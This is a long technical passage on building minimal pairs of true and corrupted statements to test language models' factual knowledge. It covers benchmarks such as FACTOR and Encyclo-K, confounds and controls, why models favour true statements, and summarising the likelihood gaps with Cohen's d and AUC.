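Templates produce short, uniform sentences. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduced FACTOR, a method that uses a language model to alter existing sentences, so that facts are tested as they appear in real documents. The models involved are now old, but the pipeline is still a useful pattern.

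They took one sentence of at least ten words from each document and kept all the text before it as context. InstructGPT, an early instruction-trained model from OpenAI, then wrote several false versions. The prompt told it to list its planned edits before writing the new sentence, which encouraged small changes. There were five types of error. One of the original sentences says that a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, after completing his term in another post, and the false versions changed it as follows:

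- **Entity:** he became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands.
- **Predicate:** he declined the position.
- **Circumstance:** the year became 1987.
- **Coreference:** "he" and "his" became "she" and "her", which no longer fit the person in the context.
- **Link:** "after" became "before".

Muhlgay and colleagues then applied two automatic filters. The first kept a new sentence only if a classifier trained to recognise contradictions gave a probability above 0.6 that it contradicted the original, or above 0.3 for coreference errors. The second scored both sentences with the smallest GPT-2 model and discarded any false version whose average log-likelihood was more than 0.2 below the original's. They chose three of the remaining candidates for each item, with different error types where possible.

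The fluency filter removes false sentences that GPT-2 scores low, whether the score is low because the sentence is clumsy or because GPT-2 has stored the fact it contradicts. In the items that remain, GPT-2 scores the true sentence little or no higher than the false one. This probably makes the test harder for GPT-2 and similar models than for others. Filtering with a grammar checker or human readers would avoid this problem.

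Muhlgay and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 97.5% to 98.3% of the corrupted statements were false and 94% to 97% were fluent. Only 84% to 87% were self-consistent, so a model could have rejected some of the rest for their contradictions, without knowing the facts.

The test had 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news and 236 from expert answers to specialist questions. A model passed an item if it gave the true sentence a higher average log-likelihood than each of the three corrupted versions, so guessing would score 25%. The best results among GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on expert answers. Larger models usually did better, and adding retrieved Wikipedia text to the input also helped.

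Models that predicted text better did not always get higher FACTOR scores. OPT-66B predicted Wikipedia text less well than the much smaller GPT-J-6B but scored higher on the Wikipedia items. Muhlgay and colleagues had people annotate text generated by models that ranked differently on the two measures, and the FACTOR score better reflected factual accuracy. This supports the use of false alternatives, since the likelihood of true text alone reflects style and vocabulary as much as facts.

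### Giving the model categories of error

In *Encyclo-K*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to long textbook statements. They collected 21,525 statements from 62 university textbooks and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write a false counterpart for almost all of them. They prompted the model to identify the core concepts, choose a kind of error, rewrite the statement in the same academic style, and explain the error it had introduced.

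The prompt included six suggested kinds of error: replacing one concept with another, reversing cause and effect, altering a detail, placing something at the wrong time, breaking the logic, and widening or narrowing the scope of a claim. The last is a useful addition to the types above because it can make a statement false without changing any of its concepts. For example, "Some metals are magnetic" becomes false if "some" becomes "all".

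In one example, the true statement describes solving the equation *Ax* = *b* by multiplying both sides by the inverse of the matrix *A*. In the false version, only the left side is multiplied, which gives *x* = *b*. A careful reader can detect the error from the rest of the statement, so this item tests reasoning as well as stored knowledge.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 200 of the false statements and confirmed that all were false, though in five the explanation did not match the error. The errors were also hard to spot, even for DeepSeek-R1, which had written the false statements. When it judged single statements as true or false, it was right only 69.28% of the time.

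*Encyclo-K* combines its statements into multiple-choice questions and grades the answers, so researchers would have to adapt the items before scoring them by likelihood. One obstacle is that the statements average about 334 tokens, so averaging the likelihood over every token would shrink the gap between the true and corrupted versions to almost nothing. Cutting each statement down to the sentence that changed would be better.

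Differences in style can also affect the comparison. If a model rewrites the false statement but not the true one, the two may differ in phrasing throughout, and machine-written phrasing may be easier for models to predict. Researchers can limit this effect by allowing only a few words to change, or by having the same model paraphrase the true statement too.

### Checking the items

The corrupted statement has to be false, which is hard to guarantee. "Marie Curie was born in Poland" and "Marie Curie was born in the Russian Empire" are both poor corruptions because both are true, since she was born in Warsaw in 1867, when the Russian Empire ruled it. In LAMA, the listed answer for a country that borders Germany was "Poland", so "Denmark" was marked wrong even though it also borders Germany. A fact missing from a knowledge base may still be true, so a knowledge base alone cannot confirm that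 a corrupted statement is false. It is safest to use relations with a single answer, check each false answer in a second source, and have a person read a sample of the finished pairs.

The two versions should also match in length and word frequency. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) show that true answers tend to be more common in text than false ones. For three sets of factual exam questions, they retrieved passages related to the answer options, without using the question, and counted how many passages were closest to each option. With Wikipedia as the source, always choosing the option with the most passages scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. The pattern was often similar whether language models or people wrote the false answers, so generating them automatically does not remove the difference in how common true and false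 answers are.

A researcher can cancel much of the frequency effect by exchanging answers between two facts. Erwin Schrödinger was born in Vienna, so his statement can take "Warsaw" as its false ending while Curie's takes "Vienna". Suppose the log-probability of a city after a name is the sum of two parts:

$$\log P(\text{city} \mid \text{name}) = f(\text{city}) + a(\text{name}, \text{city})$$

Here *f* is the city's general likelihood after "was born in", and *a* is the adjustment for the particular person. Writing C and S for the people and W and V for the cities, the two gaps add up to

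$$G_C + G_S = a(C,W) - a(C,V) + a(S,V) - a(S,W)$$

The cities' general likelihoods cancel in the mean gap because each city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. If "Vienna" is 1 nat more likely because it is the more common birthplace, Curie's gap falls by 1 nat and Schrödinger's rises by 1 nat, so the mean is correct even though the individual gaps are not. The cancellation also holds for per-token averages if all four statements have the same number of tokens.

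Making several corruptions per fact reduces the influence of an unlucky choice. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured how much this helps in a related task, detecting facts that a summary leaves out. They replaced a fact in the source document with a false alternative and recorded the change in the average log-likelihood of the unchanged summary. The likelihood should fall more if the summary mentions the fact than if it omits it. For Falcon-7B, the AUC rose from 0.809 with one alternative per fact to 0.820 with two and 0.825 with three. Using two alternatives instead of one also halved the variation caused by the choice of alternatives.

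A test of stored facts can use three or four false versions of each fact, since each version needs only one more pass through the model. The researcher should average the gaps in likelihood for each fact before combining facts, so that a fact with four false versions does not count four times.

### Controls for what remains

Even well-matched pairs can contain unnoticed cues. Replacing the subject with an invented one is one way to estimate their effect. No model can have stored an invented person's birthplace, so any gap between "Warsaw" and "Vienna" after an invented name comes from the cities, the template or the sound of the name. Suppose that after a French-sounding invented name, the model assigns "Warsaw" a probability of 0.002 and "Vienna" 0.004, a total gap of −0.7 nats. The gap for Marie Curie in the earlier example was 3.9, so her name adds 4.6. This is the same calculation as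 the PMI correction, with the invented name in place of the neutral phrase.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for inventing convincing names. It counts which groups of letters follow one another in real names, then generates new names with the same pattern, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Soldovadago. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks against a database of place names, biomedical resources and word lists, as well as web searches, but notes that these checks cannot guarantee a name is absent from the training data.

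When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often real and invented names appear in it. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) did this for the Pythia models, which were trained only on a text collection called the Pile. Depending on the relation, the median real entity appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training portion, and the median invented one between 0 and 2 times. Names from fiction are a poor substitute for invented names. As *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, many of them probably appeared in training data, so a model may have learned "facts" about them.

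Another control changes the wording but keeps the meaning. If replacing "Warsaw" with its Polish name, "Warszawa", lowers the score almost as much as replacing it with "Vienna", then much of the gap may reflect a less expected word rather than a false claim. Karkehabadi and colleagues ran this control on four models, subtracting the average effect of harmless rewrites from the effect of the false replacements. The AUC fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. Four of the 80 items had no usable rewrite, so the two ranges cover slightly different items, but the drop is large.

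The score also responded to the particular fact. When Karkehabadi and colleagues assigned the replacements to the wrong items, the AUC was at most 0.553, and deleting unrelated text gave results close to 0.5. They edited a source document and scored a separate summary, so the effect of wording could be larger or smaller in a minimal pair. In their task, the effect was large enough to make the control worth running.

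A third comparison uses a model trained before the facts existed, which cannot have stored them. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, used such a model to test whether a modern model judges news claims by remembering what happened. They gave 2,554 claims to Qwen3-14B and compared its probabilities for "True" and "False" before and after replacing the names with placeholders. The share of true claims that it recognised fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. Removing names also removes information, though, so the claims might have become harder to judge.

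Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. The share of true claims it recognised rose from 39.4% to 68.6%. They conclude that most of Qwen3-14B's fall came from losing access to remembered outcomes. GPT-2-XL is a weak comparison because it judged only 60.6% of the original claims correctly, when always answering "False" would have been right for 67.9%. A further check is more convincing because it found that removing names lowered Qwen3-14B's confidence about three times as much for true claims as for false ones, whereas GPT-2-XL's confidence changed by nearly the same amount for both.

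Researchers can also check minimal pairs about recent events by running them on a model trained before those events. The earlier model's mean likelihood gap between true and corrupted statements should be near zero. A clearly positive gap means that the true statements can be identified from wording or general plausibility. The earlier model should be as close as possible in size and design to the one being tested, so that the main difference is the date of the training data. Researchers also need to check when each fact became known, which may be long before the event. The organisers announced the host city of the 2024 Olympics in September 2017, so text from late that year could already include it.

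## Why a model tends to find true statements more likely

Training adjusts a language model to give more probability to whatever token comes next in the training text. It doesn't indicate which statements are true, and a false sentence counts as much as a true one. If true statements still score higher, the reason must lie in what people write and in how models generalise from it.

The simplest explanation is that the true statement usually appears more often in the training text than the corrupted one. On average, a model predicts its training text best when its probabilities match the frequencies in that text. Suppose writers complete "Marie Curie was born in" with a city 100 times, naming Warsaw 90 times and Vienna twice. A model that matched these frequencies would give the true statement a total log-likelihood ln(90/2), or about 3.8 nats, higher than the false one. If most writers named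 Vienna, the model would give the false statement the higher likelihood.

Such a model cannot independently check where Curie was born. It has stored which city people name as her birthplace, and this information is factual because most of them are right. That is enough to count as latent knowledge, though the model would store a popular error in the same way.

Real models follow the counts only roughly. For each interval of 20,000 training steps, *LMEnt* (2025) compared how often a fact's subject and answer appeared together with whether the model learned the fact. The model recalled frequent facts better overall, but it forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared over 1,000 times in an interval and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

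### How likely the message is and how well it is formed

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* gives a more general account of where a sentence's probability comes from. Its subject is grammar. It assumes that a writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, either correctly or with an error. The probability of a string of words *s* is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\,\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

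Here *P*(*m*) is the probability that someone wants to express the message *m*, and *g* is 1 if the writer follows the rules of the language and 0 if not. A sentence can therefore be improbable because few people would want to say it or because it is badly formed. "Cordelia went to the store" is less likely than "He went to the store", although both are grammatical, because Cordelia is an uncommon name. A likely message can outweigh a grammatical error. GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

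A minimal pair removes the influence of the message. If *s* is the correct wording of a message and *s*′ contains one error, the account leads to two approximations:

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

Here *ε* is the small probability of making an error. The quantity *A*, which we treat as constant, depends on how many errors are possible and how common similar messages are. Subtracting one line from the other removes *P*(*m*), so if a message is a million times rarer, both scores fall by about 14 nats and their difference stays the same.

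The paper tests this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the account predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. Differences in log-probability also tracked differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. In English, this relationship was weaker for less closely matched pairs, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern. The account also explains why the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap so much when the sentences aren't paired, because their messages vary far more in probability than their forms do.

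### From grammar to facts

Applying this account to facts is an inference that the grammatical experiments do not test. The two sentences in a grammatical pair share a message but differ in form, whereas "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Vienna" are equally well formed but differ in message. Comparing the likelihoods of the two Curie sentences therefore cancels the effect of form and leaves a comparison of how probable their messages are.

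One can divide the probability of each message into the chance that a writer mentions Curie's birthplace at all and the chance that the writer then names a particular city. The chance of mentioning her birthplace is the same for both statements, so it cancels too:

$$S(x^+) - S(x^-) \approx \log \frac{P(\text{Warsaw} \mid \text{Curie's birthplace})}{P(\text{Vienna} \mid \text{Curie's birthplace})}$$

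What remains is the model's estimate of how often writers give each answer, including any general bias towards common city names.

The grammatical account relies on most sentences people write being grammatical, and extending it to facts requires most statements on a topic to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthplaces and capitals in encyclopedias but fails for popular misconceptions, where, by the same reasoning, a model should find the false statement more likely.

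Srey and colleagues describe the grammatical account as closely related to their own method, which scores one claim after a factual and a non-factual introduction. They also work out how much it helps when an error affects both likelihoods. Suppose the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same mean, a standard deviation *σ* and a correlation *ρ*, and the researcher knows what share of the claims is true. If one converts the score into a probability of truth, the calibration error (the typical distance between that probability and the actual share of true claims) is at most

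$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With *σ* = 1, the limit is 0.35 for unrelated errors and 0.11 for a correlation of 0.9. An awkward phrase or rare name should lower both likelihoods, so a high correlation is plausible, but Srey and colleagues leave this question to experiments. The formula applies to one claim under two introductions. In a minimal pair, errors cancel in a similar way only to the extent that the two statements share the features that make them less likely.

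### Training on correct and incorrect mathematics

If models only matched frequencies, a model trained on equal numbers of true and false answers should not favor the true ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics. In the main experiments, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. For some models, the errors were random, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11. For others, the incorrect solutions used a consistent false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, in every problem of the same type.

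With random errors, the largest model in these experiments, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. Most of this preference comes from probability being split among different errors. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and ten wrong answers 5% each. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely as the correct one.

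Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50% of the probability. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0%, compared with 77.6% when the only alternative was the error that had appeared in training. The smaller models stayed below 50%, perhaps partly because they had failed to learn the arithmetic.

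In a companion collection, each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution. The result for the largest model was similar, and smaller models also showed the effect.

| Parameters | Correct share with random errors (%) | Correct share with a consistent false rule (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3.5 million | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 59.0 | 50.0 |
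| 86 million | 59.4 | 50.1 |

The models showed essentially no preference for correct mathematics over a consistent false rule. In the main experiments, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to differences in solution length.

The preference for correct solutions over random errors is modest, but it is stronger than their frequencies in the training data would predict. When Krestnikov trained models with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution received 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

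A model might favour the truth because it is easier to compress. Correct mathematics follows a compact set of rules, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. The title refers to this explanation, but the paper's later experiments did not support it. In two experiments designed to identify this mechanism, scores in pairwise comparisons rose, but the correct solution's share against all possible errors stayed flat or fell. In the November 2026 version, Krestnikov withdraws the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, and treats compression as a motivation for the work.

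Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In another experiment, the false answer was the correct one plus a number that a digit in the problem selected from a fixed table. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 43.4% with these predictable errors and 54.9% with random ones. The difference persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. But the correct answer received 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the digit selected, so the low overall share could reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false rule.

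In tests of facts, scattered mistakes can therefore produce a large gap on their own. If half of all writers gave the wrong birthplace for Curie but spread their errors evenly over 20 cities, a frequency-matching model would favour Warsaw over each of them by about 3 nats. If that half all named Paris instead, the gap between Warsaw and Paris would be zero. So a test set should include the most common mistake wherever there is one. A gap against an arbitrary city shows that the model has stored a common answer, but not that it can tell that answer from an equally common error.

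### When the false system is more common

Krestnikov also varied the proportions of correct and incorrect solutions, using the smallest model. With a consistent false rule, the model followed the majority.

| Share of training solutions that were false (%) | Pairs in which the false solution scored higher (%) |
|---:|---:|
| 50 | 52.8 |
| 60 | 72.2 |
| 70 | 85.3 |
| 80 | 90.4 |

Divided probability does not affect these figures, because each problem has only one false solution. With random errors, the correct solution was still the more likely one in 59.9% of pairs when nine solutions in ten were wrong. This is not evidence of a preference for the truth, because no single error was as common as the total suggests.

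The finding about consistent errors also held for ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, always changing a given name to the same false one, and mixed the original and altered paragraphs equally. Models gave the original the higher probability in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. Within the experiments, however, a positive gap reflects the majority view in the training text, and it indicates truth only because the majority is usually right.

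### How much short word sequences explain

A model might also match frequencies in a shallower way, by learning which words tend to follow a short phrase. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how much of a model's behaviour such patterns could explain. They used three quantities to predict the log-probability a model gives a word: the word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the earlier part of the sentence. They tested over 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

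Early in training, the three quantities together explained up to 98% of the variation in log-probabilities, and word frequency mattered most. Longer sequences became more important as training continued. The share of variation explained then fell, most in the largest models, but after the earliest steps it never dropped below half.

This result does not show that short sequences explain half of the gap between true and false statements. The study compared different words in different sentences, where frequency varies enormously, but a well-made minimal pair holds much of that variation constant. The study also used only sentences with no capitalised word after the first, so the test contained almost no names and hardly any facts about particular people or places.

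Learning a word sequence can be a way of storing a fact. A model that had learned only the five-word sequence "Curie was born in Warsaw" would have stored her birthplace, but in a very rigid form. A researcher can check whether a model relies on this sequence by separating the name from the answer, as in "Marie Curie, who shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, was born in Warsaw". If the model still finds "Warsaw" more likely than "Vienna", the five-word sequence cannot explain the difference.

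Even if a model still favors the true statement after rewording, it may do so only because the words are related. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) report in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that base models often gave more probability to a car getting a parking ticket "by the brake" than "by the explorer". Similarly, a model could give "Warsaw" more probability because it loosely associates the city with Curie, even if it has not stored the fact that she was born there.

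### Words that occur together and facts a model can use

Even a gap that survives rewording may come from information that the model can use only in limited ways. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, distinguish between learning that words occur together and learning a fact that supports further reasoning. They propose two likelihood ratios to tell these apart:

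$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Warsaw} \mid \text{Marie Curie was born in})}{P(\text{Vienna} \mid \text{Marie Curie was born in})}$$

$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Warsaw} \mid \text{Marie Curie was born in})}{P(\text{Warsaw} \mid \text{Marie Curie was not born in})}$$

The comparison ratio is the ordinary minimal pair test in another form. With the earlier probabilities of 0.2 and 0.004, the ratio is 50, and its logarithm is the total gap of 3.9 nats. The negation ratio measures how much the model's prediction changes when the sentence denies the fact. If "Warsaw" still had a probability of 0.19 after "was not born in", the ratio would be only 1.05, which suggests that the name and the word "born" are enough to trigger "Warsaw".

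Zhang and colleagues invented 20 pairs of linked facts, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that it is famous for its lion. They then trained existing models on one of two kinds of text. The plain text stated each fact in ten wordings, while the indirect text linked the names through a temporary clue. For example, a passage might state that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. Paris appears with France no more often than London or Rome does, so a model has to work out the connection to predict the colour.

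Models trained on the plain version had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1. In models trained on the indirect version, both ratios were clearly raised. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models questions about the facts, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Accuracy of LLaMA 3 8B (%) | Plain statements | Indirect clues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct questions | 100 | 100 |
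| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Questions in the reverse direction | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Questions that need common sense as well | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Questions that combine two facts | 38.8 | 92.5 |

After training on plain statements, the model could name the animal Copperton is famous for, but it usually failed when the question called the city "the capital of Andoria" instead. The larger LLaMA 3 70B did no better, scoring 35.0% on such multi-step questions. The difficulty was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered 61.3% of multi-step questions after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on indirect clues.

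The two kinds of learning also changed different parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues undid the training in different sets of layers and measured the effect. After training on plain statements, answers to direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. Resetting the upper two thirds and training again on the same statements raised accuracy on two-fact questions from 38.8% to 51.2%.

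These results are a good reason not to treat a positive pair gap as proof that a model can reason with a fact. They do not show that most gaps in ordinary models are rigid, because Zhang and colleagues added a few new facts to already trained models, whereas the original training text presents a well-known fact in many ways. The negation ratio is also misleading for a model that handles "not" badly, since it will be near 1 even for facts the model can use. Questions that combine two facts are a better check.

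### True statements near other true statements

The explanations so far concern individual facts. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model can predict text better by estimating how reliable the passage is. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

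The paper looks for this pattern in 2,913 news articles whose events are labeled by whether they happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect because labels of this type record whether the text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is accurate. For example, if an article correctly reports that a strike did not take place, the strike is labeled "false" even though the report is true.

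An experiment with a very small model shows how the pattern could affect learning. Each training example contained a subject and its attribute, followed by another subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct in 99% of examples and random in the rest. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training examples. Its internal activity began to separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, it became less confident about the second attribute whenever the first was wrong. The delay makes sense because recognising such rare errors improves predictions only slightly. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether an example is true improves the prediction of the second attribute by only 0.06 nats on average, compared with 0.69 if half the examples were false.

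LLaMA 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, shows a similar sensitivity to context. When it completed statements about which language a person speaks, the probability it assigned to the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving its internal activity in the direction associated with true statements tended to raise the probability again, so the model had not lost the fact when its likelihood fell. This supports the idea that a model can have knowledge its outputs do not always reveal. In the small model, however, "true" only means the attribute that was most common in training, so that experiment cannot show that a model recognises truth where most of its sources are wrong.

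For a minimal pair, the text before the two statements should be identical and contain no doubtful claims, since a false sentence there could shrink the likelihood gap even for a well-learned fact. An error early in a long statement can instead widen the gap. In "Marie Curie was born in Vienna and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903", the wrong city might also lower the probability the model assigns to the correct year, so the gap would reflect more than her birthplace. Short statements that end with the changed detail avoid this problem.

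## Cohen's d as the summary of the gap

Scoring a test set gives two lists of average log-likelihoods, one for the true statements and one for the corrupted ones. Cohen's d, named after the American psychologist Jacob Cohen, divides the difference between their means by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary within each list:

$$d = \frac{\bar{A}^{+} - \bar{A}^{-}}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+ - 1)\,s_+^2 + (n_- - 1)\,s_-^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}$$

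The plus signs mark the true statements and the minus signs the corrupted ones. For each list, *Ā* is the mean score, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of statements. A set of minimal pairs has as many true statements as corrupted ones, so the pooled variance is the average of the two variances. A positive d means the true statements score higher on average. Using surprisal as the score gives the same value with the opposite sign.

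### Six pairs worked through

This table gives invented scores for six minimal pairs, in nats per token.

| Pair | True | Corrupted | Pair gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −3.8 | −4.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2.6 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −4.4 | −4.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | −3.3 | −3.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean | −3.2 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

The squared distances of the true scores from their mean add up to 3.42. Dividing by five, one less than the number of statements, gives a variance of 0.684. The corrupted scores have a variance of 0.792. The rest is short:

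$$s_p = \sqrt{\frac{0.684 + 0.792}{2}} = 0.86, \qquad d = \frac{-3.2 - (-3.6)}{0.86} = 0.47$$

The average true statement therefore scores a little under half a standard deviation above the average corrupted one.

### Why not use a simpler number

The mean gap in nats is the obvious alternative, and it converts directly to a probability ratio. A gap of 0.4 nats per token means that the tokens of the true statement are on average about 1.5 times as probable as those of the corrupted statement, since $e^{0.4}$ is 1.49.

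Raw gaps are hard to compare between models, though. A model computes a numerical score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If further training doubled all of these scores, "Warsaw" would go from 50 times as probable as "Vienna" to 2,500 times, and the gap in nats would double. The order of the cities would stay the same, and the model would have learned nothing about Curie. The gap also shrinks in longer statements. Cohen's d is unaffected by any change of scale that applies equally to all the statements, including a switch from nats to bits, because its numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

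A p-value answers a different question. As *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) explains, it indicates whether a difference is reliably different from zero, but not how big the difference is. For two independent groups of *n* statements each, the usual test statistic is

$$t = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

A d of 0.05 means almost no separation between the groups. With 100 statements per group, t is 0.35 and the p-value is about 0.72. With 10,000 per group, t is about 3.5 and the p-value is about 0.0004, although d is the same. This problem is worse with language models than in psychology, because scoring another thousand sentences takes little compute. *Generalized Cohen’s d for Multiple Means and Polytomous Settings* gives this dependence on sample size as the reason for using effect sizes, and cites a count in which the share of articles in prominent psychology journals that report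 an effect size rose from 48% to nearly 100% in 20 years.

Pair accuracy is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap. If every gap in the table were ten times smaller, pair accuracy would still be 100%, while d would fall from 0.47 to 0.05.

Cohen's d shares one of pair accuracy's weaknesses. In one of his experiments with small models, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules behind the incorrect solutions from one to two. Pair accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the correct solution's share of the probability stayed at about 48%. Pair accuracy rose because the incorrect solutions now split the remaining probability between them, leaving each one less likely than the correct solution. A d calculated from those pairs would probably have risen too, because it also compares the correct version with one wrong version at a time.

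### Small, medium and large

Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* describes how he arrived at these values. He preferred researchers to judge an effect against earlier results in their own area, but recognised that most would want a shortcut. For the middle of the scale, he used real examples, such as the heights of women and men, and proposed that a medium effect should be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer".

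Cohen also acknowledged that the thresholds for these labels were arbitrary, according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* quotes his 1988 book, which recommends them "only when no better basis for estimating the index is available".

Researchers have since extended the labels in different ways. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* calls a d below 0.2 small and reserves "very large" for values above 1.5. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, call values below 0.2 negligible and those above 1.2 very large. A d of 1.3 is therefore large in the first paper and very large in the second.

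Some fields have replaced Cohen's values with their own, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of published effects. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites values of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* criticizes this approach. An effect can be larger than most in its field and still be too small to matter. There is also no collection of published effects for likelihoods of true and corrupted statements. It is better to give the number and explain what it implies than to call it medium.

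### Converting d to AUC

One way to explain a d is to convert it to an AUC, the chance that a random true statement outscores a random corrupted one. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation *σ*. If one draws a true and a corrupted statement independently, the difference between their scores also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is *dσ*, and its standard deviation is *σ*√2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The chance that the difference is above zero is then

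$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

| d | AUC |
|---:|---:|
| 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 |

Even what Cohen called a "large" effect leaves a lot of overlap between the likelihoods of true and corrupted statements. With a d of 0.8, a randomly chosen corrupted statement has a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen true one 29% of the time.

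The six invented pairs can be used to check the formula. Comparing every true statement with every corrupted one gives 36 comparisons. The true statement scores higher in 22 of them and ties in one, so the AUC is 22.5/36, or 0.625. The formula gives 0.629. It can be further off for real scores, which may be skewed or clustered, so it is safer to calculate the AUC directly when the individual scores are available.

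The conversion also works in reverse, so d can be computed for papers that publish only an AUC. Srey and colleagues, for example, gave AUCs by language for perplexity, which ranks statements in the same order as the average log-likelihood. The last column of this table lists the d values computed from their AUCs with the formula above.

| Language | AUC of perplexity | Equivalent d |
|---|---:|---:|
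| English | 0.724 | 0.84 |
| German | 0.660 | 0.58 |
| French | 0.657 | 0.57 |
| Thai | 0.584 | 0.30 |
| Hindi | 0.560 | 0.21 |

These equivalents are rough because Srey and colleagues did not report d, and the conversion assumes normal distributions. The claims are the same in every language, so the subject matter cannot explain the drop from English to Hindi. The models may have weaker access to the facts in Hindi, or their scores for Hindi sentences may vary more for other reasons, such as how the tokenizer splits words. Neither AUC nor d can distinguish between these explanations, because both measures compare statements about different facts.

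### Differences between facts count as noise

This is the main weakness of d for minimal pairs. In the six-pair example, the model gives every true statement a higher likelihood than its corrupted version, by a fairly steady margin. Yet d is only 0.47, between small and medium on Cohen's scale.

The reason lies in the denominator. Some facts involve common names and familiar phrases, so both versions score well, as in pair 1. Others involve rare names, so both versions score badly, as in pair 5. To see how much this matters, let *m* be the average of the two scores in a pair and *g* the pair gap. The true statement then scores *m* + *g*/2 and the corrupted one *m* − *g*/2. Averaging the variances of these two expressions gives

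$$s_p^2 = s_m^2 + \frac{s_g^2}{4}$$

In the example, the pair averages have a variance of 0.733 and the gaps have a variance of 0.02. The pooled variance is 0.733 + 0.005 = 0.738, so over 99% of it comes from differences between facts. Calculating d therefore loses most of the benefit of using matched pairs.

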